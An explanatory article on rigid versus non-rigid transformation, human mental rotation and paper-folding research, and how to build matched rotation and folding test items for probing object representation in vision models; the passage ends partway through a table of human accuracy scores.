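# Rotation and Folding Tests for Object Representation in Vision Models

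## Rigid and non-rigid change, and what counts as representing an object

A sheet of paper turned over on a desk keeps its shape. Its corners stay the same distance apart, and only its position changes. If the sheet is folded down the middle, its outline changes and some of its corners move closer together. It is still the same sheet, made of the same material, with any writing in the same place on the paper.

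Vision models are computer programs that take in images and produce outputs such as a label, a caption or a point where a robot should grip. Most are neural networks, which learn from large numbers of example images instead of following programmed rules. A network can label a photograph correctly because its internal activity tracks the object, or because it tracks colours and textures that usually go with the label, and you can't tell which from the label alone. Researchers can use rotation and folding tests to find out, by giving the network images of an object before and after a change and checking what its internal activity preserves. The full version, which matches rotation items with folding items, is a proposal that combines parts from psychology, geometry and computer vision.

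### Turning an object, and why a mirror image is different

A rigid transformation is a movement that keeps the distance between every two points of an object. In three dimensions every such movement comes down to a rotation and a shift, so one formula covers them all. If $x$ is the position of a point before the movement, its position afterwards is

$$x' = Rx + t$$

where $R$ is a matrix that does the turning and $t$ is the shift, the same for every point. For two points $x$ and $y$, the shift drops out on subtraction and leaves $x' - y' = R(x - y)$. A rotation matrix changes the direction of an arrow and never its length, so the two points end up exactly as far apart as they began.

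A mirror also keeps every distance. The mirror image of a right shoe is a left shoe, and a tape measure gives the same numbers on both, but no amount of turning makes one into the other. The reason lies in the determinant of $R$, a single number computed from the matrix. For any matrix that keeps lengths it is either +1 or −1, and a negative sign means that the matrix swaps left-handed for right-handed. An object that has not yet moved has determinant +1. Turning it changes $R$ gradually, so the determinant could only reach −1 by passing through the values in between, and no length-preserving matrix has those values. (Some mathematicians count reflections as rigid transformations all the same. Here the term covers only movements.)

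Two exceptions matter when building test images. A plain mug has a plane of symmetry, so it is identical to its mirror image. A flat shape can also become its mirror image by leaving the plane. Sliding and rotating a paper letter F on a desk can't make it a backwards F, but flipping it over does.

### Folding, bending and breaking

A non-rigid transformation changes the distance between some points of an object. Hodgkiss, Gilligan and colleagues (2018) used this criterion to classify mental rotation as rigid and mental folding as non-rigid in *Spatial cognition and science achievement*, a study of schoolchildren aged 7 to 11.

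Folding is a non-rigid transformation in which flat parts stay rigid and turn about the creases between them. With a single crease, one half of the sheet stays still and the other half follows $x' = R(x - c) + c$, where $c$ is any point on the crease and $R$ is a rotation about the crease line. Points on the crease do not move, so the two halves stay joined. Because a fold rotates part of an object, it is closely related to ordinary rotation even though it is non-rigid.

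Suppose two marks lie 10 cm apart on a line that crosses the crease at a right angle, each 5 cm from the crease. After a 90 degree fold, the two marks and the point where the line crosses the crease form a right triangle with two sides of 5 cm. The straight-line distance between the marks is then $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} = 7.07$ cm, but the surface distance, measured along the paper, is still 10 cm. For a fold through any angle $\theta$, the straight-line distance is $10\cos(\theta/2)$ cm, which falls to zero when the sheet closes flat. If both marks are on the same half of the sheet, folding changes neither distance.

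The mathematics of origami uses the same two distances. In *(Non)existence of Pleated Folds*, Demaine, Demaine and colleagues (2009) define a proper folding as a placement of the sheet in space that preserves distances along its surface, and a rigid folding as one in which each face also stays flat and moves as a rigid body. They proved that if all the creases are straight, the faces that lie wholly inside the sheet must stay rigid. *On Rigid Origami I* (2018) gives conditions under which every piece is flat and has only turned and shifted.

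The parts of a real folded sheet may not stay flat. A letter folded once has no interior faces, since both halves run to the edge of the sheet, so either half can curl. Demaine and colleagues also proved that the pleated hyperbolic paraboloid, an origami model known since 1927, cannot fold along its standard creases alone. They suggest that physical models contain extra creases, possibly many very small ones. Computer graphics can easily produce perfectly flat parts, but the parts of folded paper in a photograph are only approximately flat.

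Bending spreads the change over the material and leaves no crease. Bennett-Pierre, Shipley and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a novel measure of non-rigid, ductile spatial skill*, separate continuous changes, such as bending a sheet or a string, from piecewise ones, such as folding paper or breaking a rock. If the strip between the two marks curves into a half circle, the marks end up 6.37 cm apart in a straight line but stay 10 cm apart along the paper. A fold of about 101 degrees brings them equally close, so one pair of marks is not enough to distinguish a fold from a bend. Additional marks make this possible, because a fold preserves the straight-line distances within each half, while a bend shortens them all along the curve. Unlike folding or bending, breaking cuts the path through the material.

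| Change | Straight-line distances | Surface distances |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or shift | Kept | Kept |
| Folding | Kept within each flat part, altered between parts | Kept |
| Bending without stretching | Altered across the curved region | Kept |
| Breaking into pieces | Kept within each piece, altered between pieces | Kept within each piece; no path between pieces |

Dough and stretchy cloth fit none of these rows, since pulling them alters the surface distances too.

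### Following a change inside a network

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use. The image enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A researcher can record the numbers at any layer. Nothing marks what each number represents, so the researcher needs a readout, which is a rule or a small trained classifier that extracts an answer from the numbers. The simplest readout compares two embeddings and counts the images as showing the same object if the embeddings are similar enough. A trained readout learns from examples which combinations of numbers separate, for example, flat sheets from folded ones. One readout can miss information in an embedding that another finds.

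A model's internal activity $f(x)$ on an input $x$ can be invariant or equivariant under a change $g$ to the input. It is invariant if it stays the same, so that $f(gx) = f(x)$. It is equivariant if it transforms predictably, so that $f(gx) = T_g f(x)$ for some operation $T_g$ that depends on the change but not on the image. Invariance is the special case in which $T_g$ leaves the activity unchanged. For example, a number that stays at 0.8 however the sheet turns is invariant. The coordinates of a point that moves around a circle in step with the sheet's rotation are equivariant, and a readout could recover the angle from them.

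Researchers can measure both equivariance and invariance. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) reports that, for image representations of the time, $T_g$ could be learned from data and was a simple linear operation. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) describes computing an invariance score for each feature and averaging the scores over a layer. This average can rise or fall from layer to layer.

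Invariance is evidence about objects only if different objects still produce different activity. A network that gave every image the same embedding would be perfectly invariant to rotation and folding, but useless. Exact invariance in an early layer also persists in all later ones, as *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) points out. Later layers work only with what earlier layers pass on, so if an early layer gave a flat sheet and a folded sheet identical values, no later layer could recover the fold. If the invariance were only approximate, a faint trace of the fold might remain for a later layer to amplify.

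These definitions fit best when $g$ acts on the image itself, as in turning a photograph on a table. Turning a solid object in depth reveals sides that the first image did not show, and folding a sheet can hide half of it. These changes happen to the object, and the network receives only images from before and after. For depth rotation and folding, equivariance can therefore only mean that the network's activity changes with the object's pose or fold angle, to the extent that the images determine it.

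### Four things a network might represent

A greeting card with a red dot on the cover can be photographed closed, half open and from several sides. At minimum, a network might represent image features: patches of colour, edges and textures, and their positions in the picture. Two photographs then match to the extent that they share these features. Turning the card a little or opening it slightly preserves most of them.

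A network might instead represent familiar views of a category. Its training images probably included many greeting cards, some closed and some half open, and it could give them all similar embeddings without working out their shape. This makes testing harder, because such a network can answer correctly on both rotation and folding if its training images covered both. Theories of human vision offer precedents. The philosopher Green, in *A Pluralist Perspective on Shape Constancy*, discusses models of object recognition that use only viewer-centred representations, which record a shape's layout relative to the observer and so change whenever the viewpoint does.

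Image features and familiar views are both appearance-based representations, meaning internal activity that tracks how an image looks and supports no further inference about the object. An object-based representation tracks the object's identity, parts and structure as its appearance changes. One candidate is rigid three-dimensional shape, which Green calls determinate shape. It consists of the solid's lengths and angles, recorded relative to the object's own axes, and it stays the same from any viewpoint. But a card has different determinate shapes when it is closed and when it is half-open, and a record of those shapes doesn't show that they belong to the same card.

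The remaining candidate is a structure that stays the same when the object deforms. For the card, that is two flat rectangles that share an edge. Green calls this compositional structure, which includes the shapes of the parts and the places where they join, but not the angles between them. On Green's account, the visual system encodes an object as a tree, with a node for each part and a link for each joint. The angle is attached to the link but can be changed separately, so opening the card changes the angle and nothing else in the tree.

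Green's evidence that people represent something like this includes an experiment by Barenholtz and Tarr. They showed people a shape with a body and a limb, followed by two altered versions. In one, the limb had turned about its joint with the body. In the other, it had turned by the same amount about its endpoint, which moved the joint. People reliably judged the version with the intact joint to be more like the original. A template that records only where local features lie does not predict this preference.

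Compositional structure fits a card, a stapler or a walking cat better than it fits an uncreased sheet of paper. The sheet has one part and no joints, and folding it creates a joint. Folding preserves distances along the surface, so the network would have to represent which point of the material is which. That is a stricter requirement, and success with hinged objects would not show that a network meets it.

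### Why the question is one of degree

A network may carry several of these representations at once, perhaps in different layers, and each may hold over a limited range. Activity might stay stable through a 20 degree turn but not a 90 degree one, or through the opening of a card but not the crumpling of a cloth. Human vision does not offer a single standard either. Green's *A Layered View of Shape Perception* argues that people represent an object as having many shape properties at once, at varying degrees of abstraction. Even for rigid objects, Green treats constancy for determinate shape as an ideal that perception often only approximates. People tend to see solid objects as compressed in depth, so an object's apparent shape changes somewhat as it turns. Coarser properties, such as parallel sides, stay more constant than exact lengths.

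*Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, a 2026 Vision Sciences Society symposium, describes humans as distinguishing things, which are rigid and expected to keep their shape, from stuff, which is expected to deform or pour. Folded paper fits neither category well because it is a thing that changes shape.

There is also evidence that people drop detail when they reason about what objects will do. In *An Approximate Representation of Objects Underlies Physical Reasoning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that people use a fine-grained shape for recognition and a coarser "body" for tracking and collisions. Video games similarly draw a detailed figure but use a simpler shape to compute its collisions. The paper's experiments used flat, irregular shapes with a dent in one side. If people fill in part of the dent, they should treat the dent's surface as closer than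 it is.

In three experiments, people's responses to dented shapes best fit a body between the exact outline and the convex hull, which is the outline a rubber band would make around the shape. In the first, one shape stopped short of another, which then moved off, and 147 participants rated whether the first shape had caused the movement. For the same gap, they generally gave higher ratings when the collision point lay inside the dent. In the second, 178 participants pressed a key when they thought a moving shape would reach one that had vanished. They pressed about 2 milliseconds late on average for dented sides and 34 milliseconds late for bulging ones. In the third, a shape passed behind a screen and sometimes came out with a piece added. Participants noticed the addition 22 percentage points less often when it filled the innermost part of the dent than when a piece of the same area sat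 elsewhere in the dent.

It is less clear how specific the coarse body is to physical reasoning. A version of the third experiment with still images gave the same overall pattern, and Li and colleagues suggest that holding a shape in memory for two seconds may be enough to coarsen it. Filling-in also varied, from about 22 percent of the shape's area in the first experiment to about 5 percent in the third. All participants were adults in the United States recruited online, and none of the shapes folded or bent.

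Still, the result is relevant to what we should require of a network. An object-level world model is an object-based representation that the network also uses to predict what happens to the object next, and people seem to make such predictions from an approximate form. When participants could compare two shapes side by side with no time limit, they spotted nearly every difference, so they could see the detail but did not use all of it in the physical tasks. A network that lost the scalloped edge of a greeting card but kept its two panels and hinge might have all it needs to predict how the card will open.

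## How people rotate and fold objects in the mind

Psychologists have timed people imagining rotations since 1971 and imagining folds since 1972. They still disagree about whether the two tasks use the same ability.

### Turning solid shapes

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. Participants pulled one lever if both drawings showed the same shape and another if not. In half of the pairs, the second object was a copy of the first, rotated by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, it was a mirror image, usually also rotated.

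Mirror images make good wrong answers because they keep every length in the original object. With unrelated shapes, a participant could have noticed a feature that only one object had, such as a longer end, and answered without imagining any rotation.

In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, response times rose linearly with the angle between the two objects. They averaged about 1 second when the objects had the same orientation and 4 to 6 seconds, depending on the person, when they were 180 degrees apart. Only 3.2 percent of answers were wrong. Shepard and Metzler estimated the average speed of mental rotation at roughly 60 degrees per second, which makes the response time about $1 + \theta/60$ seconds for an angle of $\theta$ degrees, or 4 seconds at 180 degrees, the fast end of the range. All the participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other.

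The experiment also compared pairs that differed by a turn in the plane of the picture with pairs that differed by a turn in depth. A turn in the plane only rotates the drawing, while a turn in depth lengthens some of its lines and shortens others, so the drawing changes shape even though the object doesn't. The depth pairs took no longer, though they should have if people had been matching drawings. This is fairly good evidence that people compared solid objects, although Shepard and Metzler left out any view in which one part of the object completely hid another.

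The straight-line relationship between angle and response time is weaker evidence about the process itself, since any procedure whose work grows evenly with the angle would produce it. However, Shepard and Metzler found that response times fell by no more than 20 percent when participants knew the axis and direction of the turn in advance. They tentatively concluded that participants spent about 80 percent of a typical response time on something like rotation and the rest preparing for it.

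### Folding a cube

In *A chronometric study of mental paper folding*, Shepard and Feng (1972) showed participants the six connected squares of an unfolded cube. Two arrows marked edges on different squares. Participants decided, as fast as they could, whether the marked edges would meet when the squares were folded back into a cube.

Lovett and Forbus (2013), in *Modeling Spatial Ability in Mental Rotation and Paper-Folding*, work through an item with three folds. A base square stays on the table, and squares A, B and C extend from it in a row. The first fold, between the base and A, lifts A upright and carries B and C along, so three squares move. The second, between A and B, brings B over to form the top of the cube and carries C, so two squares move. The third, between B and C, brings C down to form the last wall, so one square moves. The total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 square movements.

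Response times in Shepard and Feng's paper-folding task rose linearly, from 2 seconds to about 15, with the total number of squares moved, counting a square once for each fold that moves it. This total can be larger than the number of folds. A row of $n$ squares beyond the base takes $n$ folds, but its total is $n(n+1)/2$, so rows of one, two and three squares have totals of 1, 3 and 6.

It is odd that mental folding takes longer as the total number of squares moved increases, because when someone folds a real sheet, everything beyond the crease moves together, and three squares take no longer than one. Lovett and Forbus infer that people mentally turn the squares one at a time. They argue that people do this because the position of each square determines where the next fold happens. For example, the crease between squares A and B starts out flat on the table, but after the first fold it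 is the top edge of an upright wall, so someone who has lost track of A can't place the crease.

Rotation seems to require less detail. Lovett and Forbus cite a 1976 experiment by Cooper and Podgorny in which people took no longer to rotate a 24-sided outline than a 6-sided one. Lovett and Forbus suggest that people simplify a shape before rotating it, and they used a computer model to estimate how much detail people can leave out in each task. Li and colleagues' finding that people use a coarse body to reason about collisions is consistent with this.

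A folding item can require several turns, each about a different axis, while a rotation item requires only one, so the times from the two tasks do not show that non-rigid change is harder to imagine. The central result for rotation is that people take longer to imagine larger turns. Shepard and Feng's cube task could not test whether the same is true of folding, because every fold in it is 90 degrees.

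### The punched hole

A second folding task is the Paper Folding Test, also known as the punched hole test, which Ekstrom and colleagues published in a 1976 kit of cognitive tests. Ainooson and Kunda's *A Computational Model for Reasoning About the Paper Folding Task* describes its 20 items. Each item shows a square sheet being folded one to three times and then a hole being punched through the folded sheet. Participants pick which of five drawings shows the sheet unfolded. They have three minutes for each half of the test.

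For example, suppose someone folds the right half of a 12 cm square sheet over the left, then the top half down over the bottom, and punches a hole 2 cm from the left edge and 3 cm from the bottom. The hole goes through four layers. Opening a fold reflects each hole across the crease, so a hole at position $x$ produces another at $2c - x$, where $c$ is the position of the crease. Opening the second fold adds a hole at a height of $2 \times 6 - 3 = 9$ cm. Opening the first adds two more, both $2 \times 6 - 2 = 10$ cm from the left edge. The unfolded sheet has four holes, at (2, 3), (2, 9), (10, 3) and (10, 9).

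The two folding tasks run in opposite directions. In the cube task, the participant starts from edges that are far apart on the flat paper and works out whether they meet after folding, which is a question of straight-line distance. For example, if the arrows mark the far edge of C and the opposite edge of the base, the edges are four square-widths apart along the paper but touch in the finished cube. In the punched hole test, the layers start out together, and the participant works out where the holes lie on the unfolded paper, which is a question of distance along the surface.

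The punched hole test also differs from cube folding in the kind of folds it requires. Its folds close completely, so each can be treated as a reflection in the plane, whereas a cube's folds stop at 90 degrees and leave the plane. Ainooson and Kunda wrote a program that solved all 20 punched hole items with a stack of flat images, reflecting part of the sheet at each fold, though they don't claim that people solve the test this way. A high score on the punched hole test is therefore weaker evidence of a three-dimensional representation than a high score on cube folding.

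### The case for separate skills

Psychologists traditionally treated rotation and folding as different skills, largely because of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. *Looking beyond seeing*, for instance, uses a model in which rotation and transformation are separate factors that may correlate. But the results of factor analysis depend on which tests are included, and Bennett-Pierre and colleagues point out that there have been too few tests of non-rigid change for a proper comparison.

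Atit, Shipley and Tikoff (2013) developed a test of bending in *Twisting space*. Participants see a bent sheet of clear plastic with a star and a circle printed on it. They have six seconds to decide whether the star would be to the left or right of the circle if the sheet were flat. Scores on the punched hole test predicted scores on this test, but rotation scores did not. One would expect this if folding and bending shared a non-rigid skill.

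*Breaking new ground in the mind* (Resnick and Shipley, 2013) compared geologists with organic chemists. Both groups deal with rotation in their work, but only geologists deal with things that break. The breaking test used images of broken words, with pieces of the letters displaced in different directions. The two groups did about equally well on rotation, and the geologists did better on breaking. The comparison doesn't show whether geology teaches the skill or attracts people who already have it. Either way, the result is evidence that the two abilities are separate, though it does not directly concern folding.

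Sex differences provide another argument, though a weak one. Men usually do better than women on mental rotation, but most studies find no such gap on folding. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues, however, found that men did better on both, by 0.78 standard deviations on rotation and 0.36 on folding, with no reliable difference on bending.

### What the correlations show

The same study allows a more direct comparison, because 147 adults, most of them students, took all the tests. The folding test was the punched hole version. In a new test about knots, participants identified the previous step in tying a knot, matched a knot to the same knot in another material, or judged whether pulling one end would undo it. The correlations were as follows, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

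| | Rotation | Folding | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | .53 | | |
| Bending | .31 | .47 | |
| Knots | .54 | .59 | .33 |

If people had one skill for rigid change and another for non-rigid change, folding should correlate more strongly with bending than with rotation. It correlated slightly more with rotation, but a gap of .06 in a group this size could easily be due to chance.

Of the three older tests, rotation and bending had the weakest correlation (.31), and folding seems to account for most of it. If the two were related only through folding, their correlation would be about .25, the product of their correlations with folding (.53 × .47). When Bennett-Pierre and colleagues predicted bending from both folding and rotation, folding had a weight of .42 and rotation had a weight of .08, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This replicated the result of Atit and colleagues.

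The pattern fits the geometry quite well, since a fold has something in common with both a rotation and a bend. But Bennett-Pierre and colleagues suggest that some of the correlation could come from the similarity between the folding and bending tests. In both, people see a flat sheet with one or two marks on it and have to work out where the marks end up.

The knot test results are evidence against a simple scale from rigid to non-rigid. Rotation and folding predicted knot scores, and bending did not. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues had expected bending and folding to predict them and rotation not to, because string bends continuously, as a plastic sheet does. On items about the same knot in different materials, however, folding and bending were the predictors. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues think people may solve those items by matching patterns, without imagining any movement. In the other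 items, people must work out what happens when the string moves, so these items may have more in common with rotation. If so, it matters whether a test requires imagining a movement, as well as whether that movement is rigid.

The correlation of .53 between rotation and folding means that one score accounts for about 28 percent of the variation in the other. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error. Correcting for the reliabilities that Bennett-Pierre and colleagues report (.85 for rotation and .77 for folding) raises the correlation to about .66, still well short of 1. Some of what the tests share may not be spatial, since both also correlated at .28 with a vocabulary test.

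### The case for a shared process

Correlations cannot show whether two tasks use the same mental process, so other researchers have trained people on the tasks. Wright, Thompson and colleagues (2008), in *Training Generalized Spatial Skills*, had 17 people practise mental rotation and 14 practise cube folding for 15 to 20 minutes a day over 21 days. They added a picture of a finished cube to the folding items so that both tasks involved comparing two images. Everyone took both spatial tests and a test of verbal analogies before and after the training.

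Both groups improved on the task they had not practised. The rotation group's average time on folding fell from 2.68 to 1.88 seconds, and its errors from 15.7 to 11.3 percent. The folding group's average time on rotation fell from 3.17 to 2.34 seconds, and its errors from 16.4 to 12.0 percent. Times on the verbal test fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, which suggests that the gains came from more than getting used to computer tests. However, there was no comparison group without practice on either task, so some of the improvement might have come from taking the same spatial test a second time.

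The response times weaken the result's support for the shared-process view. Wright and colleagues split each person's times into a slope, the extra time for each step up in difficulty, and an intercept, the part that does not depend on difficulty. If practice had sped up a shared process of transforming objects in the mind, the slopes should have become flatter. The folding group's slope on rotation did not improve, going from 240 to 261 milliseconds per level, while its intercept fell from 2.69 to 1.82 seconds. The rotation group's slope on folding did fall, but no more reliably than its slope on the verbal test. Wright and colleagues suggest that people became faster at taking in the picture and starting the transformation. Both tasks use this skill, but it may be separate from the skill of rotating or folding.

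Hilton, Raddatz and Gramann (2022), in *A general spatial transformation process*, looked for a brain process shared by rotation and folding by recording electrical activity from the scalp while people did both kinds of task. In both, the signal was more negative between 400 and 800 milliseconds after the picture appeared than in a baseline task that needed no transformation. The signal came from two sources in the parietal lobes, towards the back of the head.

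The signal grew with difficulty for rotation but not for folding, and this difference came from the source on the left. People took longer on harder items in both tasks, but those whose times rose steeply on one did not tend to show steep rises on the other. If both tasks relied on a single process that ran at each person's own speed, these slopes should have been correlated. Hilton and colleagues still consider the evidence for a general process stronger than the evidence for two distinct ones. Their recordings support some shared activity, but the unrelated slopes are hard to explain if folding is just repeated rotation.

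One possible reason for the difference is the fixed fold angle. Harder rotation items usually have larger angles, while harder items in the usual folding tasks have more squares, each still turning through 90 degrees. If the brain signal increases with the angle, it would grow with difficulty in rotation tasks and stay the same in folding tasks, even if both tasks used the same process.

*Is mental folding a series of mental rotations?* (Jeung, Gramann and Hilton, 2024) proposes an experiment to answer the question in its title. Participants would complete cubes using folds of either 50 or 90 degrees, with either four or six faces carried in total. A stronger signal for the larger angle would count as evidence that folding and rotation share a mechanism. The paper makes a prediction but reports no results.

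The design could also be used to study response times. If people turn one face at a time at a steady speed, the time spent turning should be proportional to the number of faces multiplied by the angle, which is 200, 300, 360 or 540 face-degrees in the four conditions. Four faces at 90 degrees should then take longer than six faces at 50 degrees. If only the number of faces matters, the six faces should take longer.

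### From human skills to test items

The geometric distinction between rigid and non-rigid change is exact, but human abilities do not divide so neatly. Rotation and folding scores overlap only partly, and knots fit neither category. A researcher can therefore use the distinction to sort test items for a network, but has no good reason to assume that each group of items measures one skill. If a network did well on rotation and badly on cube folding, the cause might be the non-rigid change, or it might be that the folding items required three turns and the rotation items only one.

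## Building matched rotation and folding tests

A fair comparison between rotation and folding requires matched pairs, each with one rotation item and one folding item that differ only in the kind of transformation.

### What each representation predicts

In one example, a card has two panels, each 5 cm wide, that meet at a vertical crease. The left panel is 8 cm tall. The right panel is 4 cm tall and joins the upper half of the left panel's edge. A second card has the same two panels, but the short one joins the lower half. It is the mirror image of the first, so all lengths, areas and colours match. Both cards have plain grey backs, so turning one over does not make it look like the other.

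The network first receives a picture of the first card, flat and facing the camera. The second picture shows either card, rotated or folded, and is always given an additional random turn in the picture plane. Without this turn, the network could succeed just by detecting whether the short panel is at the top.

Before running anything, the researcher writes down how similar the two embeddings should be under each of the four candidate representations.

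| What the network represents | Same card, rotated | Same card, folded | Different card, rotated | Different card, folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | Falls as the image changes | Falls as the image changes | About the same as for the same card | About the same as for the same card |
| Familiar views of a category | High if training covered such views | High if training covered such views | Equally high | Equally high |
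| Rigid three-dimensional shape | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Parts and joints | High | High | Low | Low |

High similarity for the same card folded fits three of the four rows, so it means little without a comparison to the different card. The gap between the same-card and different-card similarities is more useful. If a network relies on image features or familiar views, there should be almost no gap in either condition. If it relies on rigid shape, there should be a gap for rotation only, and if it relies on parts and joints, there should be a gap for both. For example, if a network scored 0.90 for the same card and 0.70 for the different card on rotation, but 0.85 and 0.83 on folding, its same-card similarity would be high in both conditions. The gaps of 0.20 for rotation and 0.02 for folding would fit the rigid-shape row.

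These predictions are idealised. A network that represents parts and joints may also encode the fold angle, which would bring "high" below 1. Rigid shape changes gradually, so a 10 degree fold barely alters it. The test therefore needs several fold angles, including large ones, to show whether the gap shrinks as the fold grows.

### Choosing the format

Pairs of still images are the obvious choice for a vision encoder that takes one image at a time. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 pairs for each of their datasets. Half the pairs showed the same object twice, and half showed an object and its mirror image. Their block shapes had five to nine cubes and extended along all three axes, and they discarded symmetrical shapes. To make the items harder, they allowed the camera's height to differ more between the two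 views. A folding test could follow the same procedure with cards instead of blocks.

However, a single picture may not show whether a card has folded. Suppose the flat card turns 60 degrees about its crease. From far away, its width shrinks from 10 cm to $10\cos 60° = 5$ cm. Now suppose the card folds instead, with its two panels each turning 60 degrees about the crease in opposite directions. Each panel narrows to 2.5 cm, so the total is again 5 cm, and without shading the two pictures are identical. They differ once the camera moves 20 degrees towards the side that the rotated card faces. The rotated card then looks 7.7 cm wide, while the folded card's panels look 3.8 and 0.9 cm wide, or 4.7 cm in total. If a model accepts several images, giving it two or three views removes the ambiguity.

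Video also shows how the card reached its final shape, but it introduces new shortcuts. A network could tell the conditions apart by the pattern of motion, because the whole card turns together in a rotation while its panels turn differently in a fold. It could also track a printed mark from frame to frame without representing the card at all. Hiding the card behind a screen during the middle of the movement prevents this continuous tracking.

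Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text, so researchers can test them with questions. Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues (2026) warn in *MentalBlackboard* that a model can answer multiple-choice questions by eliminating options, matching visible features or testing each option in turn. In their punched-hole benchmark, the model lists the holes instead. Partial credit is $M/(G + \max(0, P - G))$, where $M$ is the number of correct holes listed, $G$ the true number and $P$ the total number listed. A model that lists all four true holes and two false ones gets 4/6, or 67 percent, so it can't gain by listing holes everywhere.

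Yilmaz and colleagues produce their problems as video, still images and text. The text version is a good control, because a model that does equally well on it may not be using vision much. In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by using irregular shapes and off-grid positions, which are awkward to put into words.

One of their tasks, Hinge Folding, is close to a flat version of the matched design. The model is shown a chain of polygons and must work out how far to turn each hinge, in steps of 90 degrees, for the chain to fill a target outline. The pieces stay in the plane, so their apparent size and shading don't change. A matching rotation item would turn the whole chain. But the pieces turn about points rather than creases, so the task would provide little evidence about how models represent folded material.

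### Why rotation items are easy to pass

Some rotation items can be solved with very little information. Lovett and Forbus gave their model polygons with 6 to 24 sides. The model kept only the four longest edges of each polygon and rotated them by 60 degrees. The orientations of these edges, each a single number in a flat drawing, were enough to distinguish every shape from its mirror image. The positions of the edges alone were also enough.

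Their folding model had to store more than their rotation model because each fold sets the axis of the next. It kept the three-dimensional position and orientation of every square it turned, as well as the position or orientation of the marked edge. For two moving squares, that is five values with three components each, or 15 numbers, compared with four for rotating a flat polygon. Part of the difference comes from comparing flat polygons with a cube, and rotating solid blocks would presumably require more than four numbers. Even so, a network could pass the rotation items and fail the folding items because it retains too little detail, regardless of how well it handles non-rigid change.

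The choice of wrong answers matters as much as the choice of transformation. The human experiment behind the rotation model also used polygons with some of their points rearranged, but Lovett and Forbus left these out of the simulation, expecting them to require more detail. For folding, they made each wrong item by turning one arrow to a neighbouring edge of the same square, so finding the right square was not enough to answer correctly.

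A model can reject some wrong answers without rotating the object. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) creates wrong answers for three-dimensional rotation by mirroring the view or removing a cube. A model that can count cubes may be able to reject the answers with a missing cube by counting alone.

The two-panel cards reduce the imbalance, since each item has one main movement and both conditions use the same wrong card. But a network could still pass by a shortcut, detecting only which way round the short panel joins the tall one, because neither rotation nor folding changes this. The researcher therefore needs many card shapes and several kinds of wrong card, such as one with the joint moved by a centimetre and one with a panel of different proportions.

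### A folded sheet and a cut sheet

A second control uses two sheets that end up looking the same. The first is an 8 by 8 cm sheet with its lower left corner at (0, 0). Its right half is folded over the left along the line $x = 4$, then the top half is folded down along $y = 4$, making a 4 by 4 square with four layers. A hole is punched through all the layers at (1, 3). As in the punched hole test, each fold reflects the hole when it opens, so the flat sheet has holes at (1, 3), (1, 5), (7, 3) and (7, 5). The second 8 by 8 sheet is cut down to its lower left quarter and punched at (1, 3). It has no folds, so it has only that one hole.

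If the picture hides the thickness and the folded edges, the two squares look identical from the front, but the folded one contains 64 square centimetres of paper and the cut one contains 16. The four holes in the folded square lie on top of one another, although the holes at (1, 3) and (7, 3) are 6 cm apart along the paper.

An encoder that receives only the final picture must give both squares the same embedding, so its failure would tell us nothing about how it represents objects. The network also has to see the steps that produced the square, as a video or a row of pictures. It must then identify the correct opened sheet, and it should get credit only if it is right about both the folded and the cut versions.

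A model could also learn from the history that scissors mean one hole and that each fold doubles the number. To rule out counting, one wrong answer should have four holes in the wrong places. Sliding the hole by 4 cm instead of reflecting it gives holes at (1, 3), (5, 3), (1, 7) and (5, 7), which is the right number in a plausible pattern. Wang and colleagues use similar wrong answers for paper folding, with holes mirrored, added, deleted or moved.

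The doubling rule also fails for off-centre folds. If the crease is at $x = 6$, the right-hand strip covers the paper only from 4 to 6. A punch at $x = 5$ then makes two holes, at 5 and 7, but a punch at $x = 3$ makes one. The program behind *MentalBlackboard* could supply much of the material, since it rejects physically impossible folds and produces more than 12,000 configurations. Its creases divide the paper in half, so a researcher would have to add off-centre folds.

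In a matching rotation item, the cut square rotates a quarter turn clockwise about its centre, which moves the hole from (1, 3) to (3, 3). The fairest comparison is with a single-fold item, because both require one new position.

### What to equate, and how

Rotating a card and folding it by the same angle can change the image by different amounts. Rotating the two-panel card by 60 degrees halves its width from 10 cm to 5 cm. Folding only one panel by 60 degrees leaves the card 7.5 cm wide, and that panel has to turn 90 degrees to reduce the total width to 5 cm. Turning both panels by 60 degrees in opposite directions gives a much closer match, because only perspective and shading distinguish the folded card from the rotated one.

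Most objects are less convenient, so the researcher can generate many candidate items, measure how much the second picture in each differs from the first, and pair rotation items with folding items that have nearly the same difference. Pixel differences are a poor measure on their own because a small shift of a fine pattern changes many pixels. Distances between embeddings from the network's earliest layers are a sensible second measure.

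Occlusion is easier to match because graphics software can compute which points on the surface the camera sees. Both items in a pair should hide about the same share of the card, and both should show the joint, where the two cards differ. The software should attach the same printed texture to the surface of every card so that the print moves with the material.

A fold usually leaves one panel brighter than the other, while a rotated flat card has nearly even brightness, so a network could detect folding from the brightness step. It is probably better to vary the direction of the light and print a similar step on some of the flat cards than to remove all shading, which would also solve the problem but take away a depth cue that the network may need. Every card, including those that only rotate, should also have a visible crease.

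The number of movements should also match, because response times in Shepard and Feng's study rose with the number of squares moved. Zeller and colleagues control difficulty this way, with five levels corresponding to the minimum number of steps in the solution.

Rotation and folding tests are harder to match for human difficulty than average scores suggest. In *SpatialViz-Bench*, people averaged 85.56 percent on rotation and 80.56 percent on folding, but scores on the individual tasks differed by much more.

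| Rotation task | Human accuracy | Folding task | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional rotation | 90.00% | Paper folding with holes | 93.75% |
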